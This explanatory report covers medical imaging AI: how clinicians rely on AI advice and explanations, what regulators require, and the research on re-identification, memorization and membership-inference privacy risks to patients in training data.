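Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians 12 photographs of skin conditions each and asked for their top three diagnoses. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 percentage points. Seeing it with a written explanation raised accuracy by 17.7 points, but the difference between the two gains was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right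 only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

Written explanations helped the physicians judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI.

Doctors often don't check an answer even when they can. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category they could check against the image. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

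Researchers call this over-reliance automation bias. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that experience protected readers better, though the study had only nine readers and 20 cases. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers correctly rated 7 of 30 readings as normal, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with or without AI.

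One way to reduce over-reliance is to have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. When the AI gave written explanations, Xu and colleagues classed 19 percentage points more physicians as deferential if its advice came first. However, their measure counts every physician who was wrong on all the cases the AI got wrong, including those who would have been wrong anyway. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones barely helped, so delaying the AI's advice may also make it less useful.

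### When the explanation reveals a bad reason

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians reject an AI's answer when they can see that the reasons for it are bad. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with a standard model's predictions and three with a deliberately biased model's, according to Healthcare IT News (*JAMA research*).

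*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan press release by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density for the biased models.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which Healthcare Dive reports was not significant, even though they revealed that the models were relying on bad reasons. This is probably because a heat map shows where the model found something but not what it found. A clinician who sees a highlighted rib has to work out that the model may be estimating the patient's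 age.

Explanations that are easy to understand may also lead doctors to check less. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was usually right. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8% among physicians who saw boxes and 85.3% among the others. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, which was not a significant difference. Physicians who saw boxes accepted the advice faster whether it was right or wrong. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

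Explanations can help with errors they make easy to check. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists could use one type of explanation to verify individual lesions, but not to check how the AI had turned those lesions into a cancer stage.

The effect of explanations on clinicians' accuracy varies across studies. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that measured it. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was significant, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations.

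*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight (15.7%) of the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not significant.

### Validation or explanation

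Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021, before most of these experiments, that doctors should not rely on explanations to judge individual AI decisions. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* points out that a heat map over part of a lung leaves the doctor to guess what the model found there, and people tend to assume it found what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues would prefer that developers validate models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals. Doctors prescribe paracetamol on a similar basis, because trials have established its effects even though researchers only partly understand how it works.

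Later evidence mostly supports them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that explanations affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but do not necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also argues that verification is a more reliable basis for trust. However, the evidence that explanations make wrong advice more persuasive is much weaker for clinicians than for lay people. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps did not increase the harm from biased models, and Spitzer and colleagues found a large increase only with the list of five.

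Those who want explanations reply that validation can miss a fault that is also in the test data. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) discusses a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A test on other patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to send home, they could have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive. Someone who inspected the basis for the model's predictions could have noticed the problem before any patient was harmed.

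*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives a similar example, a model that used a priest's visit to predict deaths in intensive care. Such examples are good reasons to let auditors examine a model. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that use, so the disagreement is about whether doctors need an explanation with each result. Auditors have time to compare many cases and to test a suspicion by changing the input, but a radiologist is judging one patient while others wait.

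Some people also argue that consent requires explanations, because a patient deciding on surgery because of an AI's result may want to know the basis for that result. But a written explanation that omits what changed the model's answer would leave the patient less well informed than accurate figures, which the doctor could provide, for how often the software misses the disease and how often it raises a false alarm.

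The ability to contest a diagnosis is a stronger reason for explanations, because a patient who wants to dispute one needs something specific to challenge. Ploug and Holm (2020) propose that patients be able to obtain information about the data an AI system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of work between the system and the doctor. A hospital could provide most of this without a heat map. It would also need to keep the image and record the model's version so that another doctor could review the diagnosis.

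Giving no explanation is also risky. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports concern that doctors will defer to an unexplained output and reverse their own correct decisions. The mammography experiment makes this plausible. But explanations reduce this risk only if they help doctors reject wrong outputs, and the experiments with clinicians offer little evidence that current explanations do.

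### What regulators require developers to tell users

Malcom and Smith mention FDA guidance that calls for an AI's logic to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. US law exempts a decision-support program from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers a strong incentive to make the program's logic reviewable, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

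For triage software, such as Aidoc's CT alerts, US rules require labelling that covers the intended patients, the test data and the measured accuracy. The rules also define this category as software that does not mark a location in the original image, so adding a heat map to the scan might require clearance in a different category. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint, non-binding principles on transparency, advising developers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic.

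*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* overstates the EU's AI Act when it says that every clinical AI system will have to explain its reasoning to users. Article 13 requires high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy and known risks, but they must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable". These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act's separate right to an explanation of an individual decision covers other listed high-risk uses, so it generally does not extend to a diagnosis from an imaging device.

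Article 14 addresses over-reliance directly by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and disregard an output. Neither article requires a developer to show that its explanations help users reject wrong advice, and researchers seldom test whether they do. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of imaging AI used at the point of care. Two gave explanations to clinicians, and neither measured whether the explanations changed a decision.

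## Re-identification and memorized patient images

A medical imaging model can also harm the people whose scans it was trained on, even if it never diagnoses them. Suppose a hospital publishes thousands of chest X-rays without names, one of them Maria's, and a company trains a model on them. Re-identification means linking that X-ray to Maria. Memorization means the model retains details of her X-ray that it would not have learned from other patients' scans. Extraction means someone gets those details out of the model, for example by making an image generator reproduce the X-ray. Membership inference reveals only that her X-ray was in the training data.

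Re-identification, memorization and extraction don't always happen together. Someone could re-identify Maria's published X-ray even if nobody had trained a model on it, and a model could memorize it without anyone finding a way to extract it. An extracted X-ray has no name on it, so whoever extracted it would still have to link it to Maria.

### What de-identification removes

De-identification removes or replaces details that identify a patient, such as names, birth dates and record numbers. The NIH replaced patients' names with numbers in its chest X-ray collection and put black boxes over personal text in the images. In MIMIC-CXR's reports, underscores replace personal details, and in the accompanying hospital records, each patient's dates are shifted by a fixed amount. Mistakes are easy to make. In 2017, Google cancelled the release of 100,000 NIH X-rays two days before publication because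 some still contained personal information, as Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) recount in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*.

The image still shows the patient's anatomy, including the shape of the ribs and, in a head scan, the face. Publishers also usually keep the patient's age, sex and diagnoses because researchers need them.

### Matching X-rays of the same person

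Packhäuser and colleagues trained networks to recognise patients in the NIH collection, which has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 people. One network, which decides whether two X-rays show the same person, reached an AUROC of 0.994. A version of it recognised 97% of pairs taken less than a year apart and 86% of pairs taken twelve years apart. Another network ranks a collection by similarity to a given X-ray. The closest image came from the same patient 99.6% of the time, and 94.4% of the time on CheXpert, a collection not used in training.

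The attacker must already have an X-ray of a known person, perhaps from a stolen CD or a data breach. A match would reveal whatever the collection records about that person, such as other diagnoses.

The 99.6% also depends on the test collection. Nearly every X-ray must have had another image of the same patient in the collection, or the closest image could not have been a correct match. A real attacker often doesn't know whether the person is in the collection, and would need the network that classifies whether two images come from the same person. That network wrongly matched 1.8% of pairs from different people. At that rate, comparing one X-ray with all 112,120 NIH images would produce about 2,000 false matches, while the average patient has three or four images. A stricter threshold or the person's age and sex would reduce the number of false matches.

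### Faces, brains and tissue

Software can turn a head MRI into a picture of the patient's face. In *Multisite Comparison of MRI Defacing Software Across Multiple Cohorts*, nine people tried to match such pictures to photographs of the participants and got 64.9% right. After defacing, which removes or replaces the facial features in the scan, they got between 4.3% and 13.6% right, depending on the software. In 2019, a Mayo Clinic team reported that commercial face-recognition software had picked the correct MRI for 70 of 84 volunteers.

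Both tests assumed that the attacker had photographs of the people scanned. Matching within a known group like this is easier than searching the general public, as discussed in Clunie, Taylor and colleagues' *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (2024). Even so, the organisers of a large Alzheimer's imaging study have adopted defacing, according to *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4*.

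Defacing leaves the brain, whose shape is also distinctive. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, cite an earlier experiment in which brain features identified 66–73% of people after defacing. They themselves tested whether a hospital could protect patients by sharing embeddings instead of scans. They ran five frozen encoders on two collections of repeated brain scans and checked how often the most similar embedding came from the same person.

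| Encoder | Pretrained on | OASIS-2 (150 people) | MIRIAD (69 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain MRI | 92.1% | 99.7% |
| DINO-ViT | Everyday photographs | 82.4% | 98.7% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain MRI | 66.5% | 97.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain MRI | 57.6% | 98.2% |
| SAM-Med3D | Scans of many organs | 13.9% | 89.6% |

No developer had trained these encoders to recognise people. The attacker needs the encoder, which is public, and another brain scan of the same person. If that scan has no name, the attacker can link the two records but can't yet identify the person. MIRIAD scans were easier to link partly because the dataset has fewer people and about ten scans of each. SAM-Med3D's embeddings were the hardest to link, but they still revealed a patient's sex with 86% balanced accuracy on OASIS-2, compared with 68% for AnatCL's.

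Nebbia and colleagues reported in 2025 that embeddings from medical foundation models could retrieve other images of the same patient, including retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Engelmann and colleagues replied in 2026 that near-identical images explained the result. Bajar and colleagues' test is less open to this objection because it used follow-up scans taken weeks to years apart.

Neighbouring sections of one tissue sample look alike, which could let an attacker link a published pathology slide to a patient. *Anonymization of whole slide images in histopathology for research and education* describes such an attack, studied by Holub and colleagues. The attacker has slides of known patients and uses image features to find similar or consecutive sections in a published collection. The staining can also reveal the hospital, which narrows the search. According to the paper, an attacker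 who could get the original slides from the hospital's information system could read the patient's records there anyway. That is a good reason to rank this attack below the others, though a labelled slide could also leak from a laboratory that gave a second opinion.

### Matching X-rays to reports

An attacker may have radiology reports instead of images. *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight public models could match X-rays to the right reports. Among 24,587 candidate studies, the best model ranked the right report first for only 0.40% of X-rays.

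An attacker can do much better than this average. If they also know the sex, age band and radiograph view for each report, the typical number of candidates falls to 327. If they then keep only the 100 most confident matches, 67.7% are correct, compared with 25.0% using the same details without a model. If they know the year of the examination too, 99% are correct.

These figures assume that the attacker has the right reports and accurate details. Precision fell to 37.2% when the researchers added the rest of the dataset as candidates, and to 41.3% when 5% of each kind of detail was wrong. The model's confidence predicted no better than chance whether the right report was in the collection.

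De-identification can help the attacker. Because MIMIC shifts each patient's dates by a different amount, the shifted year divides patients into small groups. If the attacker has that year for both the images and the reports, guessing at random within each group would be right for 41% of the selected X-rays.

### Image generators that reproduce training scans

Hospitals sometimes propose sharing synthetic scans, on the assumption that these show no real patient. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image. The researchers trained models on four collections of scans, generated as many scans as each training set contained, and searched them for copies of the training scans. The table shows results for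 one family of models.

| Scans | Number in training | Training scans reproduced | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% |

The measured rate depends on what counts as a copy. Dar and colleagues compared embeddings and set the similarity threshold so that only 5% of training scans had a match that close among real scans from a separate validation set. As a check, they searched for copies of X-rays that weren't used to train the generator, and the method wrongly reported 5.9% of them as memorized. The 32.6% figure is therefore too high for false detections alone to explain.

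However, many of the copies were not exact. Two experts graded 50 of the X-ray copies. One judged 6 to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other judged 13 to be. Most of the rest lacked small details such as vessels or foreign objects. The experts judged 16 and 22 of 25 coronary CT copies to be exact. A copy that lacks a small vessel may still be close enough to identify someone, but Dar and colleagues did not test this.

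The X-ray model also saw each image about 3,000 times during training, which is unusually often. With 20,000 X-rays instead of 10,000, the share memorized fell to 17.7%, and to 5.7% when the researchers also limited the number of training steps. Randomly flipping and rotating the images during training reduced the share from 32.6% to 5.6%. These results give strong reason to worry about memorization in generators trained for a long time on small private collections, but they are a poor guide to how much a foundation model retains from millions of images.

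Extracting training scans from such a generator takes no special skill, because anyone who runs it will get copies. Recognising the copies is harder for outsiders, who don't have the original scans. Even developers, who do have them, can miss copies, because comparing pixels fails if the copy is slightly rotated and general-purpose embeddings can overlook fine anatomy, as Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*.

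Text prompts can make copying more likely. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, examined RadEdit, the image editor that Xiong and colleagues used to remove findings from X-rays. For a memorized prompt, the model tends to produce nearly the same image whatever random noise it starts from. Dutt ranked the prompts in MIMIC-CXR by how strongly the text controlled the image, and classed the top 1% as memorized. In those prompts, the underscores that replaced personal details contributed the most. Deleting them barely made the images more varied, so the fix probably has to come before training. This evidence is indirect because Dutt compared the generated images with one another, not with the training scans.

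Models that write text can also reproduce text from their training data. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that one published model, given the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of medical exam questions, reproduced 30 consecutive tokens in 18.2% of cases. A model could memorize a patient's report in the same way, although this result is for exam questions.

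### Measuring memorization with and without a record

A classifier doesn't produce images, so researchers need another way to find out what it has memorized. Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues did this for fine-tuned medical foundation models in *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, an audit presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained one model with a chosen image and an otherwise identical model without it, then compared the two models' losses on that image. In its simplest form, the score for image $x$ in training set $D$ is

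$$M(x) = L(x;\ D \setminus x) - L(x;\ D)$$

where $L(x; D)$ is the loss on $x$ after training on $D$, and $D \setminus x$ is the same set without $x$. Suppose the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.20 if it never saw the image and 0.90 if it did. The losses are $-\ln 0.20 = 1.61$ and $-\ln 0.90 = 0.11$, so the score is 1.50. For a typical image, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.97, which gives a score of 0.02. The model gets that image right because it learned from other patients.

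*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) uses a similar score based on whether the prediction is correct rather than on the loss. That score would miss a model that answered correctly both times but became much more confident after seeing the image.

Parampottupadam and colleagues found memorization in every combination of model and dataset they tested. The rarest class did not show the most memorization, contrary to what work outside medicine had led them to expect. Memorization also depended on how much an image stood out. When they turned images grey in two classes of similar rarity, memorization rose in one and fell in the other. On a dataset with equally common classes, the same change raised the memorization score from 0.004 to 0.480. A developer who protects only patients with rare diseases could therefore overlook someone with a common disease whose image looks unusual, perhaps because of an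 implant or an old scanner.

The score measures how much the model retains of an image, but a high score doesn't mean that anyone could reconstruct the image. Computing the score requires a second model trained without the image, and an attacker normally has only the released model.

### When memorization harms a patient

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) examines the practical harm from memorization. They tested EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's health record as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results. They argue that the risk depends on how much the attacker must already know and how sensitive the revealed information is. The same reasoning applies to models trained on images.

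The researchers gave the model part of a patient's record, with any codes for the sensitive condition removed, and flagged the patient if more than 30% of the model's continuations included that condition. This test flagged nobody when the model was given only a patient's age, but with 50 codes it flagged 202 patients for mental-health conditions, and about 72% of those flags were correct.

A model can correctly predict a patient's diagnosis without having memorized that patient's record. One flagged record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. In another case, the model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old who had been to an emergency department after falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider the second case more worrying because the record gave no clear sign of alcohol abuse. But falls are more common among people who drink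 heavily, so the model could have learned the association from other patients' records.

Their test for such cases changes a personal detail, such as age, and checks whether the prediction disappears. This can also mislead, because many diseases depend on age. A better comparison is with patients who were not in the training data. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a similar model on 228,508 patients and gave it just enough of each record to single out the patient. For people with depression, the diagnosis appeared in 16.4% of continuations if they were in the training data and 16.8% if they were not, so the model was making the same guess about both groups.

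Stibbe and colleagues then added a random label, A or B, to the end of every record. Medical knowledge can't predict a random label, so a model that gets it right more often than chance must have memorized something. The AUROC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others. A model deliberately trained too long on 1,000 patients reached 1.000, so the test can detect strong memorization. The large model had memorized a little about its patients on average, but none of the attacks reliably revealed a particular person's information. A few patients could still be at greater risk than the average suggests.

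Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of Tonekaboni's co-authors, argues that a leak poses "very little risk of harm" if the attacker must first know a dozen of the patient's test results, according to Ouyang's *MIT scientists, including an IMES faculty member, investigate memorization risk*. Someone with that much access has little reason to attack a model. This argument is persuasive if the attacker has the whole record, but less so if they have only part of it. An insurer might have years of blood tests but no record of an HIV diagnosis made at another clinic. A model that revealed the diagnosis because it had been trained on that patient's record would harm the patient.

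### When the law treats data as anonymous

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, applies to hospitals, insurers and companies that handle data for them. It gives them two ways to de-identify data. Under the "safe harbor" method, they remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs "and any comparable images". They must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under "expert determination", a qualified person concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents why. After either method, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts the data.

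The HIPAA rule does not specify whether a head MRI counts as comparable to a full-face photograph because software can reconstruct a face from it, or whether a chest X-ray counts as a biometric identifier because a network can match it to a person. It also has no separate test for trained models, and Scardace and colleagues note that it offers little guidance on memorization. A developer who trained a model only on de-identified scans could argue that HIPAA does not cover the model, even if the model reproduces some of those scans.

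Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if it relates to a person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, published draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for consultation. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. In one example, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute. Whether the data are personal for the institute depends on whether the institute could identify the patients. If the institute were working on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's ability to identify them would count instead.

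The draft guidelines set three tests for anonymity, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*. The data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person, allow anyone to link a record to the same person's record elsewhere, or support specific, meaningful conclusions about an individual. Data that pass all three tests are anonymous. If they fail one, they need further analysis, which may still show that they are anonymous.

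A public collection of chest X-rays would probably fail the linkage test, given Packhäuser and colleagues' results. Its publisher would then have to consider who might download it and what other scans they could obtain, which is harder than for data sent to one institute. The draft cites a case about a press release in which the EU's highest court considered the research skills of investigative journalists, who were among the release's likely readers.

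The EDPB's opinion of December 2024 is still the main European text on trained models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract the data of people in the training set from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through its answers, even by accident. Storing numbers instead of records is not enough to make a model anonymous. Regulators decide case by case after examining the developer's evidence. If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to it, so a hospital that uses it needs a legal basis for processing the personal data it contains.

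Dar and colleagues' generators would have difficulty meeting this standard, because running them is enough to obtain copies of patients' scans. A regulator would still have to decide whether anyone could realistically link those copies to the patients. A classifier with a high memorization score is a less clear case, because it may retain details that nobody knows how to extract. The opinion advises developers to test models against known attacks, including membership inference, which can succeed even when the attacker recovers no part of the image.

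## Membership inference: detecting who was in the training set

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a known person's record tries to find out whether a developer used it to train a model. The answer is only yes or no, and how much it reveals depends on how the developer chose the training patients.

### When membership is a secret

Suppose 3% of the patients who have chest X-rays at Maria's hospital have lung cancer. If a developer trained a model on a random sample of these patients, someone who learns that Maria was in the sample would still put her probability of lung cancer at 3%. That probability would rise to 50% if the developer used equal numbers of patients with and without lung cancer, and to 100% if the developer used only lung cancer patients. Even membership in the random sample reveals that Maria was a patient at that hospital, which matters little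 for a general hospital but could matter a lot for a psychiatric clinic.

How much an attacker learns from membership also depends on what their record of the patient already shows. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Such a blood test doesn't reveal that someone has cancer, so an attacker who has one would learn this from membership, because every training patient had cancer. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which the attacker has part of a patient's tissue slide and the model was trained on breast cancer patients. If that part shows the tumour, the attacker already knew the diagnosis.

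*Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, describes a hypothetical case in which a person recovers from cancer and applies for private insurance years later. The insurer has learned that the person's data helped train a tumour model, so it charges a higher premium, and the applicant may never find out why.

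### Comparing confidence with and without a record

Models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on. To measure this for one record, researchers train many models on random selections of patients, so that only some of the models are trained on that record. They then compare the probability $p$ each model assigns to the correct diagnosis. They convert $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because these roughly follow a normal distribution.

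Let $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ be the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds among models trained with the record, and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ the same among models trained without it. The attack's AUROC for that record is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right), \qquad d = \mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}$$

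This is the probability that a randomly chosen model trained with the record is more confident about it than a randomly chosen model trained without it. It measures the attack's success, not the model's diagnostic accuracy.

Suppose both standard deviations are 1. For a typical chest X-ray, training raises the mean log-odds by 1, for instance from a confidence of 80% to 92%, and the attack AUROC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.76$. For an unusual X-ray, training raises the mean by 3, from 80% to 99%, and the attack AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) = 0.98$. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack detects the typical X-ray in 9% of the models trained on it and the unusual one in 75%.

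A real attacker has only one released model to examine, so they train their own "reference models" on similar data to estimate how confident a model would be if its training data did or did not include the record. They then check which estimate better fits the released model. An older version of this attack needs more than 100 reference models, but a newer one needs only one or two.

Average results can hide the patients at greatest risk. If the attack AUROC is 0.98 for 10 of 1,000 patients and 0.50 for the other 990, the average is 0.505, and the model looks safe. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case from 2024 in which an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% detected one record 99.9% of the time, while the average detection rate across all records was 4%.

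### Seven medical datasets

Knolle and colleagues measured this risk patient by patient in seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 small networks on random halves of the patients and took precautions against overfitting. On average, attacks did little better than guessing in every dataset, but each dataset had a small group of patients who were much easier to detect, some of whom could be detected almost perfectly.

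They also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download, one trained on CheXpert and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Their only reference model was a third public model, trained on PadChest, so the attack required no training or specialised hardware. The attack AUROC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR one.

These two results are hard to interpret because the members and non-members came from different hospitals. For the CheXpert model, the members were all Stanford patients and the non-members were all Boston patients. The model may be more confident about any X-ray from Stanford, including those of patients it was never trained on. Knolle and colleagues reply that a real attacker would face such differences too. That is true, but the test doesn't measure whether an attacker who already knows that an X-ray comes from Stanford could tell if that particular patient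 was in the training set.

Larger models exposed more patients. On the skin photographs, the attack did not reach an AUROC of 0.95 for any patient when the smallest network was used. It reached that level for about 1 in 10,000 patients with a wider network, 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer (a larger, newer design) given 64 by 64 pixel images, and 1 in 10 with the same transformer given 128 by 128 pixel images. The last increase was the largest and came from higher image resolution, so model size is not the only cause. On CheXpert, exposure also grew with model size but was generally lower.

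The method probably overstates the risk somewhat. Jälkö and colleagues point out that models trained on random halves of one pool share many of their training patients, so their confidence varies less than it would if each model were trained on a fresh sample. If all the variation comes from the choice of patients, the true variances are about twice the measured ones. Correcting for this would lower the attack AUROC in the two worked examples from 0.98 to 0.93 and from 0.76 to 0.69. Some of the variation comes from other sources, such as the random starting weights, so the full correction can be too large. The most exposed patients would still be much easier to detect than the rest after correction.

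### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues counted how often each patient group appeared among the 1% of records with the highest attack AUROC in each dataset. In the emergency department records, patients on Medicaid appeared 126% more often than their share of the dataset would predict, Black patients 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often. A Medicaid patient's record therefore had about a 2.3% chance of being in the most exposed 1%.

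The differences were much larger for mammograms. Images with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, and images of extremely dense breasts 8.5 times as often. The models had learned only to estimate breast density, without any tumour labels. A developer therefore can't assume that patients with a sensitive diagnosis are safe just because the model doesn't predict that diagnosis.

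These figures compare patients within one dataset. There is always a most exposed 1%, even if a model reveals almost nothing about anyone, so a group's over-representation in that 1% doesn't measure how likely an attack on its members is to succeed.

Small groups tended to be over-represented, though the correlation was weak to moderate. A likely reason is that a network can learn to recognise a common kind of image from many patients, but relies more on the individual record when the image is unusual. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since Parampottupadam and colleagues found that the rarest class was not the most memorized.

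### Small heads on frozen encoders

Knolle and colleagues trained whole networks, but the developers of many products built on foundation models train only a head. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested how much such heads reveal about who was in the training set. They used three frozen encoders: BiomedCLIP, RAD-DINO and the general-purpose DINOv2. They trained 200 heads on each encoder, using random halves of 10,500 patients, then repeated the experiment with two other random splits. The heads were either linear or small neural networks with 512 hidden units. The table gives the results on CheXpert.

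| Encoder and head | Diagnostic AUROC | Attack AUROC | Members detected at a 0.1% false positive rate | Patients with an attack AUROC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, neural network | 0.731 | 0.698 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| DINOv2, linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| DINOv2, neural network | 0.715 | 0.827 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
| RAD-DINO, linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
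| RAD-DINO, neural network | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% | 59.6% |

On this dataset, the larger heads exposed many more patients and diagnosed no better. Training time mattered as much as size. When Askari and Golnari trained RAD-DINO's larger head for 5 passes through the data instead of 30, its attack AUROC fell to 0.694, the same as the linear head's, and its diagnostic AUROC stayed at 0.770. A developer can therefore remove much of the exposure with almost no loss of diagnostic performance in some cases, but on the NIH collection the shorter training lowered diagnostic AUROC with BiomedCLIP from 0.762 to 0.741. These experiments used the same random-halves design that Jälkö and colleagues criticise, so the attack AUROCs are probably somewhat too high, but this should affect both kinds of head.

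### Demographic information and exposure

A patient might be easier to detect if the embedding clearly reveals their age, sex and race. Askari and Golnari measured how confidently a linear classifier could predict each patient's attributes from the embedding, then tested whether patients with more confident predictions were easier to detect. They accounted for how many images each patient had, how unusual the images were and how large the patient's demographic group was.

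A correlation that is not significant could mean only that the test was too weak. The study therefore applied a stricter standard, requiring the whole 95% confidence interval to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. All 72 comparisons on CheXpert met this standard, and no correlation was larger than 0.035. On the NIH collection, 22 of 28 comparisons met it. The six exceptions all concerned age and the fully trained larger heads, and in these, patients whose age was easier to predict were slightly less exposed.

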